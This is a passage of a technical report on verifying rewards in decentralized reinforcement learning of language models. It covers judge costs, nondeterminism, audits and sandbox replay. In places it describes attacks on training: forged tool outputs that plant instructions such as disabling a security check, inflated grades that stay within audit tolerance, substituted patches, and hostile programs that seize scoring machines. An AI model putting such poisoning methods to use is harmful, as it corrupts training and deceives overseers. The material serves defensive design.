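Even with a limit, an attacker can waste the trusted nodes' time. If it supplies a tenth of an INTELLECT-2 step, or about 410 rollouts, and each keeps a math check busy for 30 seconds, the checks take 12,300 core-seconds, which nearly doubles the work of scoring the step. With Prime Intellect's limit of 5 seconds, the same attack adds 15 percent. For code, a program that never finishes could use 10 seconds on each of 107 tests, or almost 18 minutes in all, unless the trusted node stops after the first test that times out.

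A separate scoring cluster can make training faster as well as safer. verl's *Sandbox Fusion Example* reports that moving code checks to a remote sandbox service with more processors shortens the reward stage by 10 to 30 percent. Chambon and colleagues also got more consistent timings from a separate cluster, so using one would reduce the mismatches that occur even when no node cheats.

Even without access to the model's weights, a hostile program that takes over the machine that scores rollouts can change the rewards of every program scored there afterwards, including those from honest workers. The trainer would accept these rewards because they come from a trusted node. To prevent this, the organizers can discard the virtual machine after each program and compare the program's outputs with the expected ones on another machine that never runs submitted code. The virtual machine then needs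 only the test inputs, so the program cannot read the expected outputs.

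## Learned reward models and AI judges

Developers use a reward model or an AI judge to score qualities that a program can't check against an answer key, such as whether a proof is sound or an essay is clear. Trusted nodes can rerun either one, but this takes much more computation than a math check, and two honest machines running the same judge may give the same rollout different scores.

Learned checks also help with some problems that have an answer key. An equation or a matrix can be written in many equivalent forms, and rule-based tools often fail to recognize that they are equivalent. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which the rule-based Math Verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed about whether an answer matched the key. Human labels matched o3's judgment in 94 percent of these cases.

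### Two training runs with AI judges

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write proofs for Olympiad problems. For each of about 5,000 problems, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a grading scheme that divided 7 points among intermediate results and listed errors that earn no credit or lose points. During training, a smaller judge, GPT-OSS-20B, used the scheme to grade each proof from 0 to 7. Each batch contained 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, and an attempt could run to 50,000 tokens.

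The model first learned from proofs by a much larger model, which raised its score on the ProofBench test from 19.5 to 33.3 percent. Reinforcement learning with the judge then raised it to 44.9 percent, but added only half a point on a second set of proof problems.

Hugging Face's *QED Math Environment* packages this setup for other developers. It removes the model's private reasoning before grading, divides the grade by 7 to get the reward, and by default counts only a grade of 7 as correct. The default judge is Gemini 3 Pro, which runs on Google's servers.

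Aggarwal and colleagues used a judge with 32 billion parameters to train a model with 1.7 billion. They first trained the judge on 18,774 examples, using answers from the small model that GPT-OSS-120B had labelled correct or incorrect. They then trained the small model on 3,000 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, without giving the judge the answer key. The small model's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions rose from 35.2 to 43.4 percent. Of three reward models that output a score without reasoning, training with the best raised accuracy to 36.1 percent, and training with the worst reduced it to 29.8 percent.

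### The compute a rerun needs

Generating the reference rollout, 6,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. A 7-billion-parameter reward model needs 2 × 7 billion × 6,000 = 8.4 × 10¹³ operations to process the rollout, so its compute ratio is 22 percent. A 32-billion-parameter judge that processes the rollout and generates 2,000 tokens handles 8,000 tokens in all, so its compute ratio is 133 percent.

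These ratios overstate the time a rerun takes, because a GPU processes existing text faster than it generates new text. A model generates one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, and the GPU must fetch all the weights from memory for every token. When the text is already finished, the GPU can fetch the weights once and process thousands of tokens together. The gap narrows when a server generates many texts at once, because they share each fetch.

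The table assumes, as before, that an A100 runs at a tenth of its peak speed when writing tokens and a third when reading them. The last column uses INTELLECT-2's ratio of generation to training compute.

| Reward check | Operations relative to generation | GPU time relative to generation | A100s to score 4,096 rollouts in 21 minutes | Added to the organizers' training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
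| 7-billion reward model, reads 6,000 tokens | 22% | 7% | 3 | 30% |
| 7-billion judge, also writes 2,000 | 29% | 14% | 6 | 62% |
| 32-billion judge, also writes 2,000 | 133% | 63% | 26 | 285% |

By this estimate, rerunning a 7-billion-parameter reward model costs about as much as rerunning unit tests on a batch of only programming tasks. With the large judge, the organizers would pay almost three times as much for judging as for training.

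Judging takes much more computation relative to generation when the judge is far larger than the model in training. Suppose the 1.7-billion-parameter model in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment writes a 4,000-token answer, and the judge reads it and writes 2,000 tokens. The judge needs about 28 times as many operations as the model did. Organizers with that much compute would have no reason to ask strangers for rollouts. But the size gap is also part of why the method works, since Aggarwal and colleagues found that the model doesn't improve much unless the judge is clearly more capable.

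Long rollouts with short final answers have a lower ratio. If the QED-Nano model writes 40,000 tokens and the judge reads and writes a total of 6,000, the ratio is at most 75 percent. In practice it is lower, because the judge, GPT-OSS-20B, uses only part of its network for each token. Removing the private reasoning from the judge's input lowers the ratio, but the judge then can't take that reasoning into account. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a language model for Indian languages, found that the length of the reasoning drifted during training because the judge never saw it.

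Some judges compare answers instead of grading each one separately. With eight answers per prompt, as in Aggarwal and colleagues' experiments, separate grading takes eight runs of the judge. Comparing every pair in both orders, to offset any preference for the answer that comes first, takes 56. Choosing one answer at random and comparing the other seven with it, again in both orders, takes 14. The judge also has to read two answers in each comparison. An auditor checking one reward needs other answers from the group too, because the reward depends on them.

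### Why a second run can give a different score

Sampling is the most obvious reason a judge's grade can change between runs. A judge picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The QED environment uses a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a second run can follow a different line of reasoning and end in a different grade. Fixing the random seed prevents this only if both machines compute the same probabilities.

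A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports this both on commercial services and on a user's own hardware. It happens because computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

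The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. A GPU splits long sums into parts and computes them in parallel. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a single request gives the GPU too little work, so standard software splits its sums more finely than it would in a large batch. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Thinking Machines names this changing load as the main reason that outputs vary.

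LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model gave three or four different outputs for the same prompt over 50 trials with varying batch sizes. The number depended on the software used for attention. In a harder test that mixed prompts of different lengths, one prompt produced 18 different outputs.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and type of GPUs can also change a model's responses significantly. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. A reward model that outputs a number directly has no chain of thought to change, so its scores usually differ only slightly between honest machines. Two honest runs of a judge may give identical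 scores on most rollouts but differ by several points on a few.

A hosted judge can also change without notice. The provider may replace the model behind a name, run it at lower precision or alter its hidden instructions. Trusted nodes that audit a reward a week later might therefore be using a different judge. There seem to be no published measurements of how much such changes affect training rewards. Organizers can watch for changes by having the judge grade the same old rollouts every day. If the judge is a downloadable model, they can avoid the problem by recording a hash of its weights.

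If workers score their own output with a hosted judge, each worker needs an access key. If the organizers supply the key, a dishonest worker can use it for other requests at the organizers' expense.

### The price of repeatable arithmetic

Thinking Machines Lab released batch-invariant replacements for the standard GPU routines. They add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to LMSYS, the lab reported a 61.5 percent slowdown. LMSYS built the routines into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35 percent with two of the three attention methods it tested. In its tests of the new routines, each prompt produced the same output in all 50 trials. LMSYS also seeded the random sampling, so outputs can be repeatable at temperatures above 0.

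The slowdown can be larger on a server that also handles other work. *LLM-42* (2026) describes adding one request that needed repeatable output to ten that didn't. All 11 had to use the slower routines, and the server's total output fell by 56 percent.

Newer methods cause much less slowdown. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard routines but always gives them a batch of the same shape, which increased running time by 5.4 to 6.9 percent. In the same tests, batch-invariant routines more than doubled running time. *Detent* (2026) reports a batch-invariant system with typical delays 8 to 11 percent longer than normal. These figures come from different models and workloads, but they suggest that speed is no longer a strong objection to repeatable judging.

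Even with batch invariance, a worker and a trusted node would need the same type of GPU, software version and settings to get identical results. The RepOps library described earlier gives identical results across GPU types, but it slows the model down far more than these newer methods do.

### How a rounding error changes a reward

Suppose a reward model passes any essay that scores at least 0.5. A worker's machine scores an essay at 0.5002, and the trusted node scores it at 0.4998. The worker honestly reports a reward of 1, but the trusted node computes 0. If the other 15 essays in the group failed, this essay's advantage is +3.87 under the worker's result, while every advantage in the group is zero under the trusted node's.

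Rewards based on rankings have the same weakness. If the best of 16 essays earns 1 and the others earn 0, the top two can swap places on another machine when their scores are almost equal. After normalization within the group, one essay's advantage then drops from +3.87 to −0.26, and the other's rises by the same amount.

Using the raw scores avoids these jumps, although the group advantage still magnifies small errors when the scores in a group are close together.

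Small differences between runs of a judge don't change a whole-number grade unless they cross the boundary between two grades. The QED environment has an optional setting that turns every grade from 1 to 5 into a 1. With this setting, if one run of the judge gives a proof 5 and another gives it 6, the rewards become 1/7 and 6/7, a gap of five points instead of one.

An auditor can identify close calls in advance, at least for judges that generate text. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that rechecks a token only when the model's top choices were nearly tied, because rounding is most likely to change the output then. An auditor could similarly excuse a mismatch between grades only if the judge nearly chose the other grade.

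### Trusted nodes or audited workers

If only trusted nodes run the judge, there is no second score to compare, so rounding and sampling only add some noise to training. The organizers can reduce the random error by averaging several verdicts on each rollout, but halving it takes four verdicts and therefore four times the compute. Qu and colleagues warn that a slow judge can hold up both generation and training when the two run at the same time.

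Organizers can reduce this cost by letting workers run the judge and auditing 5 percent of the scores. With the 32-billion-parameter judge, the audit would add about 14 percent to the organizers' training cost, compared with 285 percent for judging everything. Organizers who can't afford even that could use refereed delegation or attestation instead. It is hard to decide how large a mismatch to allow between a worker's score and the audit's. If the audit accepts differences of one point and only a 7 counts as a success, a worker can turn every proof that deserves a 6 into a success by reporting a 7.

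Averaging the differences over many audits helps detect workers that inflate grades. Suppose the grades from two honest runs differ with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Over 200 audited rollouts, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.1. A worker that adds a point to half its grades shifts the average by 0.5, which is easy to detect, but one that adds a point to a tenth of them shifts it by only 0.1, which could easily be chance.

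An audit can also check the worker's own verdict instead of generating a second one for comparison. The worker runs the judge with an assigned random seed and submits the judge's full text with a model proof, and a trusted node checks both in one pass. At the speeds assumed above, the check takes 4.9 seconds on an A100 for the 32-billion-parameter judge, compared with 7.8 seconds for a new verdict. The tolerance then applies to the internal activations and token probabilities, and the reported grade must exactly match the one in the text.

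### Smaller judges

A smaller judge reduces the cost of every option, and Qu and colleagues found that it can be nearly as good as a larger one. They compared candidate judges' grades with Gemini 3 Pro's on 60 problems with several solutions each. They subtracted each problem's average grade because a uniformly strict judge does no harm in group-based training. GPT-OSS-20B differed from Gemini by 1.19 points on average, and GPT-OSS-120B by 1.16. The grading prompt made a bigger difference, with GPT-OSS-20B's error ranging from 1.21 to 1.57 across prompts in another test.

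Aggarwal and colleagues found that the judge's size mattered more. Without special training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised the small model's average accuracy to 38.8 percent, and a 32-billion-parameter one raised it to 41.9 percent. But accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was lower than with the smaller Qwen judge, reaching only 35.7 percent, barely above the starting point. The specially trained 32-billion-parameter judge raised accuracy to 43.4 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had labelled its training examples. Training a smaller judge on answers from the model it will grade may therefore be a better use of compute than running a very large one on every rollout.

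In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied how to train judges for code. They gave lists of two to five programs to models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Exactly one program in each list passed all its tests, and the judge had to find it without running any code. Random guessing would succeed 32 percent of the time.

With the full training method and up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning, the three sizes of judge averaged 44, 65 and 81 percent accuracy over four test sets. Reasoning mattered most for the largest judge, which scored 63 percent when trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens. This is a drawback for trusted nodes, because the extra accuracy comes from generating text, which is the slow part of a rerun.

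Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested a cheaper way to train the judge. In their full method, the judge generates new verdicts throughout training and learns from whether they are right. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge on a fixed set of good and bad verdicts instead cost 5.2 times less but lowered its average accuracy by about 7 points. On the hardest lists, where the wrong programs passed at least 70 percent of their tests, the cheaper method did just as well as the full one (68 versus 67 percent). The 1.5-billion-parameter judge did worse than chance with the cheaper method, mostly because it often failed to give a readable answer.

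### Programs where they are available

Even the best of these judges is a poor replacement for tests that already exist. If the 14-billion-parameter judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 8,000 to compare five programs, it takes about 7.7 seconds on an A100. At the prices assumed earlier, that costs as much as roughly 300 core-seconds on a CPU. Running the tests on all five programs takes about 170 core-seconds at the higher of the two measured rates, and the results don't depend on a judge's reading of the code.

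A reward model that scores a program without running it is a stronger competitor. Modal's *Best Open Source Verifier Models for RLVR in 2026*, a guide from a company that rents out computing power, describes CodeScaler, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind. According to the guide, its developers reported that training with its scores beat training with pass-or-fail test results by 1.82 points on coding benchmarks. Reward models like this are most useful for programming tasks that have no tests.

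For mathematics, the choice between Math Verify and a judge depends on the form of the answer. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on problems with easily checked answers, it reached 39.6 percent with Math Verify and 40.9 percent with a judge that had access to the same answers. On hard-to-check problems, the figures were 35.7 and 43.2 percent. Organizers would lose little by using Math Verify for simple answers and keeping the judge for the rest. The QED environment already divides its problems this way, sending those with a grading scheme to the judge and the others to Math Verify.

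A program can also screen rollouts before the judge grades them. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to building reward checks, recommends running quick tests first and stopping as soon as one fails, which leaves the judge fewer rollouts to grade. Simple checks can also enforce requirements that a judge misses. In the work on Indian languages, when the task called for English, training against the judge reduced the share of answers in the right script from 98.6 to 24.5 percent, an error that a short program can detect.

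Mixing the two kinds of reward takes some care because training discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and this happens more often with pass-or-fail checks than with detailed grades. The Indian-language model's developers tried a mix of 70 percent judge-scored and 30 percent program-scored prompts, which failed partly because the model almost always solved or missed too many of the problems. If filtering removes 60 percent of the program-scored groups and 10 percent of the judge-scored ones, the 70:30 mix becomes 84:16. To restore the intended balance, the organizers would have to collect more than twice as many program-scored groups per judge-scored group as planned.

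## Long tasks with tools and changing environments

To fix a bug in a software project, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code, often over dozens of steps. The reward depends on the state the model leaves behind, here the changed code. The rollout also contains observations, which are the text that the tools returned. If the tools run on a worker's machine, the worker can falsify these observations.

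A trusted node can recheck such a rollout by running the final tests on the submitted code, by replaying the recorded commands in a fresh environment and comparing every observation, or by having the model attempt the whole task again.

Rechecking is easiest when tools don't keep state. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* distinguishes tools whose calls are independent from environments, where each action affects what the model sees later. A trusted node can recheck a calculator call without repeating earlier calls, but to recheck the last command in a bug fix, it first has to recreate the files as the earlier commands left them.

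### Testing a bug fix again

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon scores bug fixes in its own training runs. Each task has a bug report, a specific version of the project's code, a set of tests and a container image that includes the code. The model works in a sandbox created from the image. When it stops, the trainer extracts a patch (a list of changes to the files) and applies it in a second sandbox created from the same image. The official tests then run there and determine the reward.

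In a decentralized run, the worker could send the patch to a trusted node, which could test it the same way. The node could then recompute the reward without trusting the worker, as with shorter programs.

Running the tests takes up most of the time in a rerun. In the *Dockerless* experiments mentioned earlier, scoring took between 41 and 180 seconds. Amazon's system, with images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, took a median of 17.4 seconds to create a sandbox when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. By these figures, a rerun takes roughly one to three minutes. Setup can take longer on other systems. In *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), ordinary containers took about a minute and a half to prepare, four times as long as the paper's lighter alternative.

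The trusted nodes also have to store the images. According to the same paper, the images for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug fixes, take up 605 gigabytes, which fits on one server. Large training programmes need far more. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the images and related files used in one week took up more than 130 terabytes. Typical images ranged from 4.1 to 12.1 gigabytes depending on the programming language, but sandboxes read only 4 to 13 percent of the data, so DeepSeek fetches each part of an image when a sandbox first needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers, this cut the total running time from more than 60 minutes to about 35.

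Reruns agree well, but the conditions have to match. Yan and colleagues graded 2,103 patches a second time in fresh sandboxes, and every verdict matched the first. However, of the 500 reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, 15 passed under some conditions and failed under others. Eleven of these depended on network access and four on processor limits.

Some tests also need files from outside the image. *InfraDev* (2026) describes tests of AI software that download model weights and datasets while they run. Trusted nodes can keep their own copies so that a missing or altered download doesn't change the reward.

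Testing the patch doesn't show that the recorded commands produced it. A worker could find the project's real fix online and attach it to an unrelated rollout. The patch would correctly receive a reward of 1, but training would reinforce commands that didn't fix the bug. To prevent this, the trusted node can build the patch itself from the recorded edits. This is simple if the model makes every change with an editing tool, but if it changes files by running scripts, the node has to run those scripts too.

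### False observations with true rewards

A forged observation is a tool output that the environment did not produce. Suppose the model searches the code for the cause of a bug, and the worker adds a line to the results that identifies the cause and gives the fix. The model writes a working patch. The patch passes on the trusted node, so its reward of 1 is correct. The model proof is also valid, because the right model processed the text, including the forged line, and wrote what followed.

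If this rollout is one of eight attempts at the task and the other seven are honest failures, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training software usually excludes tool outputs from the update, so the model doesn't learn to write the false line. But the update makes every token the model wrote in that rollout more probable, including those that relied on the hint, which the model won't have in real projects.

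An attacker could use the same method to teach a harmful habit. A forged output might include an instruction to switch off a security check before editing the code. If the model obeys and still fixes the bug, training rewards it for obeying. The attacker can also sabotage good attempts by falsely reporting that the tests failed. If the model then replaces a correct patch with a wrong one, the trusted node will correctly give it a reward of 0.

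A worker who only wants to save effort could skip the environment and have another model invent the outputs. *SWE-World* (2026) shows that models can produce plausible substitutes. During its reinforcement learning, one trained model supplies feedback on the agent's actions and another assigns the final reward, so no containers are needed. The paper reports that training was stable. A validator would probably struggle to recognize invented outputs by reading them. These outputs might do little harm if they were accurate and the trusted node still tested the patches, but the organizers could not know how accurate they were.

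### Replaying the commands

Replay checks the observations as well as the result.

1. The trusted node starts a sandbox from the organizers' image, with the agreed user account, network rules and time limits.
2. It runs the recorded commands in order, without running the model.
3. It compares each output with the observation in the rollout.
4. It runs the final tests on the files that the replay has produced.

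Replaying the commands in the environment catches invented outputs and substituted patches, because it checks that each observation follows from the commands before it. A model proof checks that the model produced each action from the text before it, so the two methods together cover the whole rollout.

A replay takes less time than the original rollout because the sandbox doesn't have to wait for the model. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's container sandboxes had a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes. In Amazon's runs, waiting for the model took 74 to 91 percent of a sandbox's lifetime. If the same proportions apply to a 17.4-minute rollout, replaying its commands would take about 1.5 to 4.5 minutes, and the whole replay, with setup and the final tests, would take roughly 3 to 8 minutes.

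A replay is inexpensive compared with generating the rollout. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as the GPUs in their runs, and this estimate includes the long waits that a replay avoids.

Huang and colleagues similarly replaced the model with a prerecorded series of tool calls when they compared two ways of setting up sandboxes, so that differences in the model's behaviour wouldn't affect the timing. Their experiment shows that recorded calls can drive a realistic workload, but they measured speed and didn't check whether the outputs matched an earlier run.

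### Generating the rollout again

The trusted node can also run the model on the task from the beginning. This takes as much model compute as the original rollout, so organizers could realistically do this only for a small sample of rollouts.

It also provides little evidence about a particular rollout, because random sampling usually leads a second attempt down a different path. It mainly gives the organizers a trusted success rate on the same tasks to compare with the worker's. To reproduce one rollout exactly, the node would need the same random seed, identical arithmetic and an environment that always responded the same way. Under those conditions, a replay with a model proof would check the same things with much less compute.

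| Type of rerun | Sandbox time | Model compute | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final tests | 1 to 3 minutes | None | False rewards and test results | Forged observations and substituted patches |
| Replay and final tests | 3 to 8 minutes | None | False rewards, forged observations and substituted patches | Text from the wrong model, unless the node also checks the model proof |
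| New rollout | About 20 minutes | As much as the original | Suspicious success rates over many rollouts | Most individual forgeries |

### Where replay breaks down

Even a simple task can give slightly different outputs on a replay, since test reports may include run times and file listings may show creation times. The comparison can ignore such details, but differences that affect later steps are harder to handle. If a package fails to install during the replay, every command that needs it will also fail.

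Longer rollouts have more opportunities to diverge. In one run that Chen, Cheang and Patel describe, the average number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 during training. If each tool output had a 1 percent chance of differing on replay, only 60 percent of honest rollouts with 51 calls would replay without a mismatch. If the chance were 0.1 percent, 95 percent would. There seem to be no published measurements of the real rate.

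Some environments make an exact replay difficult or impossible:

- Live websites change. A model that looked up a price or searched the news may get a different answer an hour later.
- Outside services keep their own state. An installation command may fetch a newer version of a package, and a command that sends a message or places an order will do so twice. When DeepSeek's earlier software recovered interrupted rollouts, it reused the recorded results of completed commands, because running them again could have repeated their side effects.
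- Clocks affect results. A login may expire, or a game may limit the time for each move. A command that timed out on a slow worker may finish on a faster trusted node and leave different files behind.
- Random and concurrent processes can produce results in a different order. Fixing a random seed doesn't determine which of two programs reaches a shared file first.
- Other agents may act in the same environment. The replay then needs all their actions as well, in the original order.
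- The state may be too large to send. A patch is small, but the result of a task on a desktop computer may be an entire disk. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, uploading 50 gigabytes takes more than an hour.

Organizers can reduce some of these differences by fixing package versions, setting an artificial clock and running processes one at a time. For websites, they could route the worker's requests through a trusted server that records the responses and returns the same ones during the replay. As they control more of the environment this way, they have less reason to leave the rest on the worker's machine.

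The organizers could also discard rollouts that fail to replay, without punishing the worker. If 40 percent of honest rollouts failed, workers would have to generate about 67 percent more to supply the same amount of training data. The remaining data would also contain fewer tasks that involve websites or concurrent programs, which may be the tasks the organizers most want the model to learn.

### Hosting the environment on trusted machines

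A trusted machine can instead run the environment from the start, while workers supply only the model's tokens. It sends a worker the text of the rollout so far, and the worker returns the model's next command with a model proof. The trusted machine runs the command and adds the output to the text. It repeats these steps until the task ends, then computes the reward.

The worker never supplies an observation, a patch or a score, so it can't forge one. Changes in websites and clocks no longer interfere with verification, because nobody has to reproduce what happened.

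Companies that train on their own machines already separate these jobs. *ProRL Agent* (2026) runs rollouts and their environments as a service separate from training. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), the agent software runs in a sandbox. A proxy forwards each request to a separate model server and records every token and its probability. If strangers owned the model servers, validators could use this record in their checks, but the network would still need model proofs.

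DeepSeek made a similar change for reliability. It used to run the software that controls the agent on the same machines as the model, so an interruption there stopped the agent too. For DeepSeek-V4.1, it moved that software next to the sandboxes, so a rollout can now continue when the GPUs become available again. In a volunteer network, another worker could take over when one disconnects, though it would first have to process the whole text of the rollout so far.

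A dishonest worker might disconnect on purpose when a task is going badly. If half of its rollouts would succeed and it abandons half of the failures, 67 percent of the rollouts it finishes will succeed. Because the trusted machine still has the text and the sandbox, it can hand the abandoned tasks to other workers.

Hosting also gives strangers a way to send commands to the organizers' machines over a long period. Checking the model proof before running each command would limit them to commands the model wrote, but some of those can still do damage. Huang and colleagues describe an agent that searched every file on the system and crashed the kernel by reading one that triggered a bug. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a setup that keeps the software managing the run on separate machines from the sandboxes, so damage to a sandbox machine doesn't directly affect it.

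The sandboxes also need protection from one another. In Amazon's earlier system, Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated program on the cluster could run commands in other sandboxes. Such a program could have changed the reward by altering files in a grading sandbox. The current system requires a separate access token for each sandbox.

### Delay, bandwidth and capacity

Hosting adds an internet round trip to every tool call. If each exchange takes an extra 0.2 seconds, 51 calls add about 10 seconds, or 1 percent of a 17.4-minute rollout. The delay matters little for a bug fix but could matter in a game with a time limit for each move.

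Hosting the environment on a trusted node reduces the worker's traffic, at least for tasks that use text. At 4 bytes per token, a rollout of 128,000 tokens takes up half a megabyte, and model proofs like INTELLECT-2's would add about another megabyte. If the worker hosted the environment, it would have to download the image instead. DeepSeek's sampled Python images averaged 6 gigabytes, which takes 8 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. Desktop tasks need more bandwidth because the model has to receive screenshots.

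The main requirement is sandbox capacity. If a run needs 4,096 rollouts every 21 minutes, as INTELLECT-2 did, and each sandbox lasts 17.4 minutes, about 3,400 sandboxes have to be open at any time. Amazon reserves two virtual processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory for each sandbox, and one of its common machine types holds 21. The run would need about 160 of these machines, costing about $770 per hour in total at the list price Yan and colleagues use.

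Much of this capacity would sit idle. A sample of Amazon's sandboxes used an average of 10.5 percent of their reserved processor capacity and 1.9 percent of their reserved memory. DeepSeek saves money by reserving more resources for its sandboxes than a machine has, since the sandboxes rarely need them all at the same time. One of its machines held as many as 1,048 containers during a sampled day. At that density, four machines could hold all 3,400 sandboxes. DeepSeek's machines are much larger than Amazon's, with an average of almost 190 cores and about 1.5 terabytes of memory, but their size explains only part of the difference in density.

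Slow and unfinished rollouts increase the number of sandboxes needed. One percent of DeepSeek's sandboxes lasted more than three hours. In one of Chen, Cheang and Patel's runs, the system started extra rollouts to avoid waiting for the slowest, and discarded 60 percent of all the rollouts it started. A run like that would start 2.5 sandboxes for every rollout it used, although many would close early.

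Some systems set unfinished rollouts aside and resume them in a later batch, so they have to preserve the rollouts' sandboxes until then. When Chen, Cheang and Patel tried this, they found no way to recover a sandbox that failed during the wait, so they counted its rollout as failed. DeepSeek's system can pause a sandbox and free most of its memory until the rollout resumes.

### How much work returns to the organizers

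Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0 percent as much as all the graphics processors in their runs, which were divided evenly between generating rollouts and training. If volunteers generated the rollouts and the organizers hosted the sandboxes, the sandboxes would add about 3 to 8 percent to the organizers' bill for training processors.

The percentage that sandboxes add to the cost depends heavily on hardware prices. The estimate uses Amazon's list price of about $20 per hour for each B200 graphics processor. If the organizers paid $5 per hour, the same sandboxes would add 14 to 32 percent. Sandboxes cost the same whichever model uses them, so they add a larger percentage when the model is small. Running as many sandboxes on each machine as DeepSeek does would reduce their cost.

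Replay needs less capacity than hosting. Replaying all 4,096 rollouts at 8 minutes each would keep about 1,560 sandboxes busy, while a 5 percent audit would need only 78. For bug fixes with repeatable commands, such an audit may be enough to deter workers who cheat for money. Hosting is safer against an attacker who wants to steer the model, because it keeps every forged observation out of training, including those an audit would miss. For tasks on live websites, hosting may be the only practical choice.

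### Decentralized systems in 2026

No public decentralized run appears to have trained a shared agent on tokens from untrusted workers while keeping the environments on trusted machines. Grail's rules come close to covering forged observations, since Templar Research says its validators check that miners haven't altered what the environment returned. But in the published training run, the model gave a single answer to each mathematics problem, so it received no tool outputs along the way. Prime Intellect's later software runs environments centrally but doesn't appear to accept tokens from untrusted workers.

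In Affine, another Bittensor subnet, miners train their own models, and the network tests and ranks the models in several environments, according to TAO Daily's *AFFINE (Subnet 120)*. TAO Daily's *Affine* says the submitted models run on Chutes, a separate network that provides computing power. Miners therefore don't have to run their own models during the tests.

TAO Daily's *Affine-I Just ‘Benched’ Qwen3-32B across Several Benchmarks* reports that one week of competition produced a model that beat Qwen3-32B on most benchmarks. Its largest leads were in software engineering, command-line tasks and finding information in long texts. TAO Daily supports the project, so the result needs independent confirmation.

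A miner in this contest has no reason to forge observations during training, because only its own model would learn from them. So the organizers have to protect the final evaluation but not the training data. But every miner has to pay for a complete training run, including the updates, which a central trainer in grail and INTELLECT-2 makes once for everyone.

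## What a correct rerun does not catch

Even if trusted nodes rerun every reward check, they confirm only that the check gives each text its reported score. The check may be wrong. The worker may have altered the text, or picked it from many attempts for a purpose of its own. A text that deserves its score can still teach the model something harmful.

### Mistakes in the check

Rule-based math checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis in which more than 38 percent of the answers a rule-based system had rejected were correct.

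A wrong rejection also distorts the advantages of the other answers in the group. Suppose two of 16 answers are correct and the check rejects one of them because of how its last line is formatted. The accepted answer's advantage rises from +2.65 to +3.87, while the rejected one's falls from +2.65 to −0.26, so training discourages a correct solution.

Cai and colleagues describe a check by two error rates. The rate ρ₀ is the probability that it passes a wrong answer, and ρ₁ is the probability that it fails a correct one. Organizers who know both can replace each reward r with

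(r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If ρ₀ is 0.1 and ρ₁ is 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. These values average 1 over many correct answers and 0 over many wrong ones. The researchers skip the group advantage calculation because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the adjustment.

Their other method needs only ρ₁. It weights the update for a passing answer by ρ₁ and the update for a failing answer by ρ₁ − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. On average, correct answers have no effect on the model and wrong ones become less probable. To estimate ρ₁ during training, the researchers sent a random sample of rejected answers to a small AI judge and counted how many it accepted.

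The table gives each model's average accuracy on six mathematics test sets, in percent. In the last two columns, the judge reviews answers that the rule-based check rejected.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based check | AI judge alone | Rule-based check with review | Review and correction by ρ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
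| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The rule-based check improved all four models despite its errors, and the correction added another 1.4 to 2.4 points. The judge alone did worse than the rules every time and left the Llama model less accurate than before training.

Errors can do more damage when they follow a pattern. In another experiment, the check accepted 20 percent of wrong answers and rejected 5 percent of correct answers in standard formats but 45 percent in unusual ones. Training with these rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 percent, whereas the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 percent. A hash of the problem and the answer determined each error, so the same answer to the same problem always got the same verdict, and trusted nodes rerunning the check would have confirmed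 every mistake.

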